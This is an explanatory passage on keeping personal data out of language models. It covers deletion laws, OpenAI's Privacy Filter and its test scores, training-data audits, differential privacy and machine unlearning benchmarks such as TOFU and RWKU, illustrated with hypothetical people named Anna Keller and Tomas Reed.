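Brokers must repeat the process at least every 45 days and delete any inferences drawn from the information, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion obligations under DROP are here!* (2026). The fine for failing to delete is $200 per request per day. Under the California Legislature's *SB 361*, brokers must also tell the state whether they sold data to or shared it with a generative AI developer in the past year. These rules could keep the nurse's number out of a future training set, but they won't change a model that has already learned it. A developer would probably argue that it isn't a broker because it sells access to a model, not her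 number.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can require a company to delete a model as well as the data used to build it. In 2021 it ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models built with users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept photos from deactivated accounts. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without proper parental consent.

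Such orders depend on how the company behaved, and the nurse can't demand one herself. Ordinary scraping of a public page is different from breaking a promise to customers. But if a company told her it had erased her number when it had only filtered the model's answers, the FTC might have grounds to call that deceptive. Deleting a whole language model would be a blunt remedy, since it would remove the minister's budget vote along with the number.

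### One model, several lines

The table shows the likely outcome when each person asks a chatbot company to remove a fact that its model holds.

| Law | Nurse Keller's number | Reed's conviction |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Erase | Depends mainly on its link with the council |
| California (CCPA) | Probably no right to deletion | No right to deletion |
| India, from May 2027 | Protected, but the erasure right may not apply | Depends on who published it |
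| Canada | Company probably needs consent | Company probably needs consent |
| China | She can refuse | He can probably refuse, except for uses such as news |

A developer normally trains one set of parameters for all these places. This causes little trouble for the nurse's number. The company can remove it everywhere because none of these laws requires the company to keep it, even those that don't give her a right to deletion.

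Reed's conviction is harder to handle. If the developer applies the strictest rule worldwide, Californians lose information that their law leaves available. If it applies California's rule worldwide, it may break the law elsewhere. It could keep the conviction in the parameters and filter answers by the user's location, but the filter would have to distinguish Reed from others with his name, and users could evade it by disguising their location. Some authorities may also want the fact removed from the parameters. Filtering by country also stops working once the developer publishes the model for download.

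## Can private data be kept out before training?

A model that never learned the nurse's phone number can't reveal it in any country, whoever downloads it. Developers can try to remove private details from the text before training, which also fits the GDPR's duty to use no more personal data than necessary. This depends on recognising those details among trillions of words. Developers can also train the model so that it learns very little from any single page, which relies on each private fact appearing rarely in the text.

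### How Privacy Filter labels text

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a language model that finds and masks personal details in text and is small enough to run on a laptop. The company was already using an in-house tool of the same name to mask personal details in its training data, after excluding sites that mainly collect personal data and removing duplicate content (OpenAI, 2025). Outsiders can test the released model but can't inspect the in-house tool.

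According to the model card (OpenAI, 2026), Privacy Filter began as an ordinary text-predicting model. Its developers replaced the output layer, which predicted the next token (a word or part of a word), with one that assigns labels. They also let the model use the text after each token as well as the text before it. Then they trained it on public and synthetic documents with the personal details marked. They used a GPT-5 model to add marks where the public documents lacked them.

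The labels cover eight categories: names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The definitions of the first six refer to private people or private use. For example, a name or phone number counts if it belongs to a private person.

Suppose the club page reads "Anna Keller, treasurer", followed by her number. The model computes 33 scores for each token. One is for ordinary text. The other 32 are split evenly among eight categories, with four scores in each for whether the token begins a detail, falls inside it, ends it, or is the whole detail. "Anna" should score highest as the beginning of a private name and "Keller" as the end of one.

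A further step, span decoding, compares whole sequences of labels and picks the valid sequence with the best total score. In a valid sequence, for instance, the label for the start of a phone number comes before the label for its end. If the filter took the top label for each token separately, it would sometimes leave the middle digits of a phone number visible. Six settings control how readily span decoding starts a masked stretch and how readily it continues one. Users can adjust them to favour recall, the share of private details that the filter catches, or precision, the share of masked details that really are private. A developer who raises recall to catch more numbers like the nurse's will probably also mask more references to ministers.

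The filter has to distinguish the two Anna Kellers by the surrounding words and whatever it learned about well-known names in training, because it doesn't check a register of public officeholders. Unlike a filter based on a list of names, it can keep "Anna Keller" in a report on the budget vote and mask the same name on the club page.

But the context is short. In each of the eight layers, a token can draw only on itself, the 128 tokens before it and the 128 after it, a total of 257 tokens or roughly 200 English words. Information can travel further by passing from layer to layer, in principle about a thousand tokens each way, but this doesn't work reliably. In one test, a user announced that a code word would later stand for an account number. The further away the announcement was, the more often the filter missed the number. The filter could make similar errors in a long article that calls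 Keller the finance minister only in its first paragraph.

The categories fit the nurse's number almost perfectly. Read literally, though, their definitions leave out the minister's private number, because she isn't a private person. OpenAI has also tuned an internal version that separates private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence. That distinction is closer to what the minister needs.

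None of the filter's categories covers health or criminal convictions. If the filter treats the minister as public, it leaves both her name and her diagnosis in the text. If it treats Reed as private, it masks his name and leaves the conviction. That resembles the Spanish Constitutional Court's compromise, except that the filter also masks his name in text about his record on the council. The legal tests distinguish between facts about the same person, while the filter goes by who the person is and the type of detail.

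### What the scores measure

OpenAI's main test used PII-Masking-300k, a set of artificial texts in six languages with personal details marked. The filter caught 98.0% of the marked tokens, and 94.0% of the tokens it masked were marked. The combined measure, F1, was 96.0%. It rose to 97.4% after OpenAI corrected the dataset with the help of GPT-5.4, which found about 10,000 details that the filter had masked but that were unmarked in the dataset. Human reviewers checked 100 of these and agreed with all of them. OpenAI did not make a similar correction for details the filter had missed, because reviewers agreed with the model on only 85% of those they checked.

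These scores don't show whether the filter can tell public people from private ones. To use the dataset, OpenAI mapped every first name, surname and username to the "private person" category, so a filter that masked every name would score very well. According to the 2025 document, the in-house tool can distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private individual's contact details, but this is an easy comparison because both the person and the type of information differ. The model card gives no score for harder cases, such as the scientist's own contact details or a local councillor's voting record.

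OpenAI acknowledges that its filter can miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials, and can mask public entities when the nearby text is ambiguous. In the sample email in OpenAI's announcement, the filter masks the date of a product launch, which identifies nobody. Missing uncommon names is a particular problem because models in Li's test recognised researchers with unique names more often. The filter may therefore fail most often for the people whom models learn about most easily.

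A filter's performance also depends on how a page presents a detail. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on short English examples, some with a clue such as "my home landline number" and some without. The table shows the share of details the filter caught.

| Detail | Clue before it | Clue after it | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
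| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |

An old membership list with fifty rows of numbers under a single "Telephone" heading is closer to the last column than to the first.

Independent results are lower and vary widely. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the released model on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages without further training. On most sets of personal data, it caught 70% to 85% of the labelled details, but only 31% to 54% of what it masked matched a labelled detail. Averaged over these tests, F1 was 0.78 for email addresses, 0.76 for phone numbers and 0.40 for people's names. Part of the gap comes from stricter scoring, since Uppala required the filter to match the exact boundaries of each detail.

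On a separate benchmark of encyclopaedia and news text, the score for names was also about 0.40 in English, but only about 0.03 in Ukrainian. The filter may have missed some names correctly, because the benchmark counts every personal name as something to find, including those of the many public figures in encyclopaedias, whom the filter is supposed to leave alone. That doesn't easily explain why the score was so much lower in Ukrainian than in English. De Bourcy and colleagues got an F1 of 0.895 in Russian, which uses nearly the same script, but they tested on artificial text written to contain personal details.

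The most worrying figure comes from Tonic.ai's *Technical deep dive*, which reports that Privacy Filter at its default settings caught only 10% of the personal details in text from web crawls. This is far below Uppala's figure, and Tonic.ai has an interest in such a result because it sells a competing product. But developers train on web crawls, so someone without a product to sell should repeat the test.

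The filter can improve quickly with examples. Training it on a tenth of the available data raised its F1 on a set of medical and legal questions from 54.5% to 96.2%. The labels in that set cover only details about the person asking the question, so the filter had to learn a new rule about whose details count. A developer could presumably teach it a rule about public roles in the same way, if people first labelled enough examples.

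### What small error rates add up to

Suppose a training collection mentions 10 million people, of whom 1% are public figures, and a filter wrongly classifies 3% of each group. It masks 3,000 of the 100,000 public figures and keeps 297,000 of the 9.9 million private people. The text still names 394,000 people, and three-quarters of them are private. Public figures would make up at least half of those still named only if the filter missed fewer than 1% of the private people. Ted makes a similar point about the whole web, where failing to protect 0.01% of people puts about half a million at risk.

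This treats each person as a single decision, but the filter checks each mention separately. Suppose the nurse's number appears 20 times and the filter misses each mention with a probability of 3%, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all 20 is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, which leaves a chance of about 46% that at least one survives. At a 20% miss rate, which is nearer to Uppala's results, the chance that at least one survives is almost 99%.

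Real errors are not independent. If the filter misses a name because the name is unusual, the filter will probably miss it on most pages. The 46% would then be too high for people with ordinary names and too low for those with unusual ones.

The 46% also understates how useful the filter is. On average, the filter reduces the 20 mentions to 0.6, and a model is much less likely to memorise a number that appears once in its training data than one that appears 20 times. Repetition also protects facts about public figures from the filter's mistakes. If the filter wrongly masks 3% of the articles on the minister's budget vote, thousands remain and the model still learns how she voted. But Reed's work on the council may appear in a single local article, and one mistake there removes it completely.

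### What audits find in training data

Most companies don't disclose their training data, so auditors have to work with public collections. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion web images with captions. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimate that at least 136,000 of the images show people's CVs. Because these are images, the counts are a poor guide to how much personal data a text collection holds, but the material comes from Common Crawl, which also supplies much of the text that language models train on.

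CommonPool's creators tried to protect people by blurring faces automatically, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the tool missed at least 100 million real faces. The creators had measured its recall at about 90.5%. At that rate, 95 million faces in a collection of a billion would remain unblurred.

For text, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives a more direct count from The Pile, a public training collection that includes emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. It reports 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear in both the original emails and The Pile's processed version. These remained even though processing and the removal of duplicates had taken out some of the original information. The two collections show that private details reach training data in large numbers, but not how many of them a model then memorises.

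### Opt-outs belong to websites

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone. Many have blocked AI developers' crawlers since 2023. CommonPool draws on crawls from 2014 to 2022, before many of these blocks existed, and its download tool ignores the current site-wide rules.

Individuals have had even less control. People can search CommonPool for their own data and ask for its removal, but only if they know the collection exists. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier image collection, and asked to have them removed, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

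The developers of the Swiss open model Apertus took more care to exclude text from sites that object to AI crawlers. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how they collected the January 2025 robots.txt files of the largest English and non-English sites, up to a million of each. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, they removed its text from all crawls back to 2013. This removed an estimated 8% of their English text and 4% of the rest. They assumed that sites without a robots.txt file had no objection.

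This kind of opt-out applies to a whole website, and the person described on a page can't control it. The nurse can't edit the club's robots.txt, and the club's site is probably too small to be on the list. The newspaper may well block AI crawlers to protect its business. If it does, the training data loses Reed's old conviction, along with the paper's reports on his council work and on the minister's budget. Opt-outs therefore remove a good deal of public-interest reporting for reasons that have little to do with privacy.

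Apertus's developers also mask personal data directly, but only in three standard formats: email addresses, IP addresses and European bank account numbers. They don't mask names or phone numbers, so the nurse's number would stay in the training data. They also skip code and mathematical text, where the patterns produce too many false matches. Matching fixed patterns takes little enough compute to be practical on hundreds of terabytes, which partly explains why the project didn't attempt more.

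The next version, Apertus 1.5, came out in July 2026. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that this version uses the same masking and the same January 2025 list, although its newest data date from April 2026. A site that opted out between those dates could still be in the training data through older crawls.

Swiss AI has changed how it responds to deletion requests. On the model page for the 2025 version, *Apertus 70B 2509*, it tells users to check back for a filter that removes people's data from the model's output, but it supplies none. The page for the new version, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, still has no such filter. Instead, the developers try to handle requests by updating the filters on their training data, and they plan to release new parameters at least twice a year.

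This approach answers a request for erasure with a promise about the next model, which is sensible if that model is trained from scratch. But Apertus 1.5 was made by training Apertus 1.0 further, so leaving the club page out of the new data doesn't remove what the first version learned from it. People can also keep using the old parameters, though Swiss AI advises them to download new ones every six months.

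### Learning less from rare text

All of these methods require someone to decide what is private. The alternative is to make the model learn little from anything that appears only once or twice. Thousands of differently worded articles report the minister's vote, while the nurse's number is on one old page. If training ignored rare text, the model would learn the vote but not the number, and no one would have to classify either Anna Keller as a public or private person.

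The best evidence that frequency matters this much comes from the Hubble models, where 16 copies of a planted biography were enough for near-perfect recovery. Wei and colleagues planted the same texts in collections of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models trained on the larger collection memorised them less. If only the proportion mattered, 16 copies among 500 billion tokens would correspond to 480 among the 15 trillion that Apertus was trained on. Nobody has shown that the relationship holds so far beyond the tested sizes, but a single club page in a modern training collection is probably quite safe.

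Developers can reduce the number of copies directly by removing duplicates. If 15 archive sites have copied the club page, a developer can keep one version and delete the rest. This removes very little of the coverage of the minister's vote, because the many articles about it are not copies of one another. But ordinary deduplication compares documents or long passages, so it won't detect that ten online directories list the same phone number in ten different layouts.

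The developers of Apertus used Goldfish loss, a method that skips about one token in 50 when training the model. The preceding 50 tokens determine which ones it skips, so the same tokens are skipped in every exact copy of a passage, and the model never learns to recite it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from old books up to 128 times and found almost no word-for-word recall. All 22 clear failures among 10,672 test passages were texts such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which the web contains in many slightly different versions. Even a different line break can change which tokens are skipped, so the model can learn from one version the tokens it skipped in another.

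Goldfish loss does little to protect a phone number. If the number takes up ten tokens, the chance that the loss skips none of them is about 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. The method prevents a model from reciting long passages, which is mainly a copyright problem, but still allows it to learn short facts.

Developers might also control when risky text appears in training. In the Hubble models, memorisation of texts planted only early in training faded. In Apertus, by contrast, passages planted earlier in training seemed more strongly memorised than later ones, though Hernández-Cano and colleagues caution that the two sets may have differed in difficulty. Hubble was the more controlled experiment on this point, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on timing alone.

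### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much a model learns from rare text. In normal training, each example pushes the parameters in some direction. A developer using differential privacy caps the size of each push and adds random noise to the total. The noise hides the push from the club page, but thousands of articles about the minister's vote push the same way, so their combined effect still exceeds the noise.

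The strength of the guarantee depends on a number called epsilon (ε). In the simplest version, pure differential privacy, the following holds for any behaviour of the finished model, such as stating the nurse's number:

P(behaviour, trained with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(behaviour, trained without it)

A smaller ε means the example can make less difference. If a fact appears in *k* examples, removing each one in turn changes the probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing all *k* changes it by a factor of at most (e^ε)^k = e^(kε). The limit for *k* examples is therefore *k*ε.

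Suppose ε is 2, and a model that had never seen the nurse's number would produce it by luck once in a million attempts.

| Examples containing the number | Largest possible increase | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 403 times | 0.04% |
| 6 | 163,000 times | 16% |
| 7 | 1.2 million times | No limit |
| 1,000 | Astronomical | No limit |

The guarantee keeps the nurse safe for practical purposes, because only one example is involved, but it puts no limit on what the model can learn about the minister's vote from a thousand examples. The model may or may not learn the vote. Protection drops abruptly as examples are added, from strong at three to gone at seven.

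In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it trained from the start with differential privacy. The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It also allows an extra probability, δ, of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which means it isn't pure and the table is only an approximation for VaultGemma. When Google gave the model 50-token openings from its training data, it detected no memorisation of the 50 tokens that followed.

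VaultGemma's privacy protection made it less capable. By Google's own comparison, it performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier, such as the largest GPT-2. Training also takes much more computing power, because each step has to combine far more examples to keep the noise from hiding the useful signal. A company competing to build the best chatbot is unlikely to accept this loss of capability to protect phone numbers.

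Ted argues that robust privacy isn't possible in the initial training on web text, and recommends differential privacy for later fine-tuning on a smaller dataset that the developer understands. VaultGemma shows that a formal guarantee is possible in the initial training too, but the guarantee applies to each sequence of text rather than to each person. If the nurse's details appear in 20 sequences, she gets the much weaker guarantee for 20. A developer fine-tuning on hospital data can group each patient's records and protect them together. On the open web, nobody can reliably tell which pages are about the same Anna Keller, so Ted's advice is still sound for most developers.

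### Where frequency gives the wrong answer

How often people have written a fact down is only loosely related to whether the public should know it. If data brokers copy the nurse's number to dozens of directory sites, differential privacy with an ε of 2 no longer gives her a meaningful guarantee, and deduplication may miss the copies because their layouts differ. A crime victim whose name appeared in many newspapers for a week has the same problem. These people often have the most to lose, because their details spread against their will.

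Only a few pages mention the minister's diagnosis now, but one leak to a tabloid could put it in hundreds of articles by the next training run. A filter that recognised health data could still remove the diagnosis then, whereas a method based on frequency would keep it, as it would the budget vote.

Public facts can also be rare. Reed's votes on the council may appear only in the official minutes and one local report. A model trained with strong differential privacy would learn little about those votes or about his conviction. Voters in his town have a legitimate interest in the votes, but the method can't keep them while dropping the conviction.

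For local officials, a developer could compensate by adding public records to the training data. Election results and council minutes are often available in bulk, and the developer could include each fact several times in different words. The Hubble results on paraphrased biographies suggest that this would work. The developer would still need a rule about which facts are public to decide which records to add.

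## Can facts about one person be removed from a trained model?

No filter catches everything, and many people will ask to be removed from models that already exist. If the nurse's phone number is in a model's parameters, the company has to remove it and keep everything the model holds about the minister with the same name. The company can retrain the model or adjust the existing parameters. Adjusting them is cheaper but may damage other facts.

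### Retraining without the club page

The surest method is to delete every page with the number from the training data and train a new model, which is called exact unlearning. Because training involves random choices, two runs on the same data can produce different parameters. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a method exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the data to be forgotten. A method can pass a list of test questions without meeting this definition.

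If a company deletes a phone number from the training data and retrains the model, the model still learns about a minister's budget vote, because the articles about the vote stay in the data. But the company needs the original data and has to pay for a full training run to remove that one number.

A developer can reduce the computation needed for retraining by planning for deletions before training. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) lists a design called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer splits the data into, say, 100 shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model after each one. To remove the club page, the developer retrains only that page's shard, starting from the last copy saved before the page was added. This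 takes no more than 1% of the computation needed to retrain on all the data.

Sharding saves less retraining if other sites have copied the page. Twenty copies spread at random over 100 shards would land in about 18 of them. Language models also need a great deal of text, so a model trained on 1% of the data would be much weaker. The company would have to run all 100 models to answer each question. Sharding can't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

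*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the developer first trains on data altered so that nobody can pick out a person with a probability above 1 in *k*, then fine-tunes on the real data. When a person asks for their data to be removed, the developer repeats only the fine-tuning, without that data. The guarantee assumes no known links between the deleted data and the rest, which is more plausible for rows in a hospital database than for web pages that mention each other.

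Retraining and sharding also require someone to find the right pages. *OriginBlame* (2026) presents a system that records who contributed each line of a training set. The system reduced unnecessary deletion by up to 101 times compared with records that covered only whole datasets. But the nurse didn't write the club page, so a search by author would miss it. The developer would have to search for her number in every format a website might use.

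### Raising the loss on one number

Approximate methods start from the existing parameters. The simplest is gradient ascent, which *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses as a baseline. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the training text. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on a forget set that the engineer writes. If the set contains the question "What is nurse Anna Keller's phone number?" with the true answer, each step makes those digits less probable.

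The same parameters also help the model produce other phone numbers, other facts about people called Anna Keller and ordinary sentences. The engineer therefore adds a retain set, with questions about the minister's vote, party and birthplace. In a method called gradient difference, the engineer minimises:

−L(forget set) + L(retain set)

Here L is the average loss. The first term falls as the number becomes less probable, and the second rises if the model gets worse at predicting the minister's facts. Another version replaces the second term with a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on the retain set.

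The first term has no lower limit. Once the model gives the number a probability of one in a billion, lowering it to one in a trillion doesn't help the nurse, but gradient ascent keeps pushing the probability down just as hard. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general performance soon drops to zero and it produces gibberish. In their smallest test, gradient ascent did best at the sixth step and then got much worse. An engineer could stop early, but the best step to stop at varies from case to case with no clear pattern.

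### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues started from a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They dropped the preferred answer and treated the text to forget as the rejected one. Their method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), minimises the average over the forget set of:

(2/β) × log(1 + *r*^β)

where *r* is the probability that the current model gives the answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The engineer chooses β, a positive number. At the start *r* is 1. As the number becomes less probable, *r* approaches 0 and so does the loss, which can't go any lower.

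The effect is clearer in the size of each push. NPO changes the parameters in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push from each example by 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β). With β set to 1, this gives:

| Probability of the nurse's number | Push under gradient ascent | Push under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the original model | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth of the original | 1 | 0.18 |
| One thousandth of the original | 1 | 0.002 |

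NPO mostly stops updating the model on an example once the model no longer produces it. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes the same as gradient ascent.

NPO still needs a retain set. When Zhang and colleagues gave the retain set more weight, the model at first forgot the targeted facts better and also kept more of its other knowledge. They suspect that the retain set preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific fact. Beyond a certain weight, forgetting got worse again.

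The model then tends to give a fluent answer with the wrong details. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success, because a model that never saw the data would also get the details wrong. This is less satisfactory for a phone number, because the model might replace the nurse's number with a stranger's, and the stranger would then get her calls.

### Training the model to say it doesn't know

To avoid invented answers, an engineer can use ordinary training to teach the model to reply "I don't know" when asked for the nurse's number, while also training it on the retain set. Maini and colleagues used 100 versions of the reply. This method doesn't push the loss up without limit, so it is less likely to damage the model badly.

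The main side effect is too much refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way tended to say they didn't know the answer even to commonsense questions. The problem is worse with two Anna Kellers because a model can reduce its loss by refusing every question that contains the name, unless the retain set includes enough questions about the minister.

The model may also learn to refuse a question without losing the fact. In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) used this method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Its score on direct questions about people it was meant to forget fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. A stranger might therefore get the nurse's number by giving the model the start of a sentence to complete.

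### Locating and editing one stored fact

Fact editing aims to change only the weights that matter for one fact. In a technique called causal tracing, an engineer adds noise to the name in a prompt until the model stops giving the right answer. The engineer then restores the model's original activations a piece at a time to find which layers bring the answer back. A small change to the weights in those layers can make the model associate the name with a different answer.

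Editing suits a correction, such as a new job for Tomas Reed, better than a deletion, because the engineer has to choose a replacement for the old value. Xu, Du and colleagues count an edit as removal only to the extent that tests show the old association is gone. There is good reason to expect traces of it to remain, because Nolte and colleagues' edited model still answered "Trump" to a reworded question, and Hochman and colleagues found backup routes for most facts. An edit tied to the name "Anna Keller" might also change the office number the model gives for the minister.

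In *To Forget or Not?*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) use a less exact method called MemFlex. They replace each private answer with a random one and calculate how every part of the model would have to change to produce it. They repeat this five times, average the results, and do the same for the facts they want to keep. They then apply unlearning only to the parts where the private facts require a large change in a different direction from the facts to keep, and freeze the rest of the model.

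*LACUNA* (2026) tests whether unlearning methods change the right parameters. Its researchers trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters to store personal data about invented people in chosen parameters. When given the correct location, even simple gradient-based unlearning removed the data better than the best current methods. This suggests that finding a fact is a large part of the problem, since nobody knows in advance where an ordinary model stores it.

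### How researchers score selective forgetting

A good score has to cover both parts of the nurse's case. Three benchmarks from 2024 introduced most of the measures researchers still use.

TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each, all written by GPT-4. They fine-tuned models on all 200 authors and then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20. Because the authors don't exist, the researchers could also train a reference model that had never seen the forgotten ones. The main measure is the truth ratio:

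truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded true answer

Maini and colleagues adjust each probability for the length of the answer. Suppose a model gives the wrong answers an average probability of 0.02 and the true one 0.10. The ratio is 0.2, so the model still assigns the true answer a higher probability, even if it no longer outputs it. If the true answer's probability falls to 0.02, the ratio is 1. They collect the ratios for all the forgotten questions and use a statistical test to compare them with those of the reference model. The test's p-value is the "forget quality", and when it is above 0.05, the test can't reliably distinguish the two models.

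They measure damage to three kinds of knowledge, from closest to the removed facts to furthest: other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. In their main example, scores fell most for the other invented authors, less for real ones and hardly at all for general facts. A company that tested the model only on capital cities would therefore miss most of the harm. Facts about the minister are probably at more risk than facts about capital cities, because the minister is much closer to the nurse, at least in name.

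RWKU, by Jin and colleagues, tests forgetting on 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia, because models have already learned facts about them. It has 13,131 questions and prompts about facts the model should forget, some of which use role play, multiple choice, other languages or reversed questions. Another 11,379 cover neighbouring facts, which it should keep. After forgetting Stephen King, for example, a model should no longer be able to answer who wrote *The Shining*, but should still be able to answer who played Jack Torrance in the film. The table gives average results for the Llama 3 model when the researchers made it forget one person at a time and allowed all its parameters to change.

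| Method | Direct questions (lower is better) | Fill in the blank (lower is better) | Neighbouring facts (higher is better) | General ability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 85.9 | 90.7 | 65.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 39.1 | 79.0 | 64.9 |
| NPO | 21.0 | 33.4 | 72.6 | 64.8 |
| "I don't know" | 13.4 | 72.7 | 67.4 | 65.4 |

General ability barely changed, while scores on neighbouring facts fell by 12 to 23 points. When Jin and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, those scores fell less, but the models also forgot less. Removing several people at once was harder. Gradient ascent began to make the model collapse at 30 people, a number that a company with thousands of requests would reach quickly.

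TOFU and RWKU both try to remove everything about a person. That would suit someone who wants to disappear from the model, but the minister wants only her diagnosis removed. KnowUnDo, by Tian and colleagues, is closer to her request. For each invented author, the model should keep the name, genre, birth details and awards, and forget the parents, email address and home address. Tian and colleagues base this split on the GDPR and the CCPA, although neither law gives such a list. The split fits the grid of roles and facts reasonably well, but a private person could object to some of what the model keeps.

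| Method (7-billion-parameter Llama 2) | Private facts forgotten | Public facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 96.6% | 2.5% |
| With a retain set of unrelated text | 97.7% | 2.4% |
| With a retain set of the authors' public facts | 90.4% | 66.0% |
| MemFlex | 83.0% | 81.8% |

A retain set of unrelated text did not protect the authors' public facts, so an engineer who wants to protect the minister's vote has to put facts about the minister into the retain set. MemFlex gave the best balance, but it still left about one private answer in six. The other methods' selectivity could also be fragile. When Tian and colleagues put "You are a helpful assistant" before each question, the model trained with the authors' public facts did much worse and gave nonsensical answers.

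### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Researchers quickly solved the easiest version of TOFU, in which a model must forget two authors. In January 2024, none of the methods Maini and colleagues tried on this version passed the 0.05 threshold. With more authors to forget, some models reached a high forget quality but had become unusable. By June, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors, where the maximum is 1. However, two authors provide only 40 questions, and a statistical test on so few can easily miss a difference. NPO with a retain set passed the threshold for 20 authors and, with adjusted weights, for 180 of the 200.

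Progress on real people is harder to judge. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on RWKU with different forget sets. NPO produced the strongest forgetting when it used a forget set that the model had generated itself. It lowered the score on facts to forget from 67.8 to 33.0, but it also lowered the score on neighbouring facts from 69.0 to 40.4. The score on a broad exam-style test fell only from 42.4 to 41.2, which supports their conclusion that the approach preserves the model's overall usefulness. But the score on TriviaQA, a test of general factual questions, fell from 40.6 to 16.6, a large loss for forgetting one person. Gradient difference with RWKU's own forget text did less damage to neighbouring facts, which scored 64.5, but it left most of the facts to forget in place, with a score of 52.6.

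A newer method targets the words that carry the fact. In *What Should LLMs Forget: Reinforcement Unlearning of Knowledge Associations*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) observe that in "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only the title needs to be forgotten. Their method, KARU, lets the model write answers, penalises each word that states the fact and rewards words of refusal. For the nurse, it would penalise only the digits. KARU also spreads probability more evenly over the alternatives, as in a model that never learned the fact, and picks retain examples from the neighbouring facts most at risk. It improved the combined forgetting score by up to 30.5% over the previous best method, while preserving other knowledge about as well.

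Rewards for refusal make such scores harder to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with four different reward schemes, all of which lowered its RWKU score on the facts it was meant to forget. Under one scheme, that score fell by a median of 0.316 across ten people, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score for neighbouring facts fell by 0.073. Some of the resulting models gave broad answers that revealed little and others refused almost everything, but RWKU's scores didn't distinguish between them. A company that relied on the forgetting score alone could end up with a model that refuses to discuss the minister.

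The choice of measure can change which method ranks higher. Xu, Du and colleagues describe a comparison on TOFU in which gradient difference strongly suppressed the forgotten facts but produced a model too different from the reference model, which lowered the method's privacy score. Leaving out the privacy score moved gradient difference above a method that had outranked it.

Some kinds of fact are also easier to remove than others. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) studied unlearning for 60 people in models that handle images as well as text. Attributes that many people share, such as gender and nationality, survived unlearning more often than addresses and birth dates, which were unique. A phone number is also unique, so it may be easier to remove. But some models that could no longer name a person's attribute could still name the person when given the attribute. Someone who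 finds a missed call from the nurse might type in the number and ask whose it is, so the company also has to test whether the model answers with the nurse's name.

### Why private people are the least tested

Maini and colleagues introduce their work with the example of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. They consider removal much less important for celebrities, who are already in the public eye. They expect people to use the right to be forgotten mainly for documents that are rare in the training data. The nurse fits this description well, but the benchmarks don't include anyone like her.

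The reason is partly ethical. To test removal on real private people, researchers would need their true phone numbers or diagnoses, and would have to find models that reveal them. Other researchers could repeat the test only if they had the same data. Tian and colleagues used invented authors because using real private data carries risks. Jin and colleagues chose famous people because they wanted facts that many models already hold.

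TOFU's fictional authors are as obscure as the nurse, but the models learned about them just before the test, from tidy questions and answers repeated over five rounds of training, whereas her number came from one untidy page among trillions of words. RWKU's facts come from real training data, but no developer has a copy of the model trained without text about Stephen King. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) points out that researchers therefore can't measure forget quality on RWKU as TOFU defines it. TOFU was still the standard test at the end of 2025, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025).

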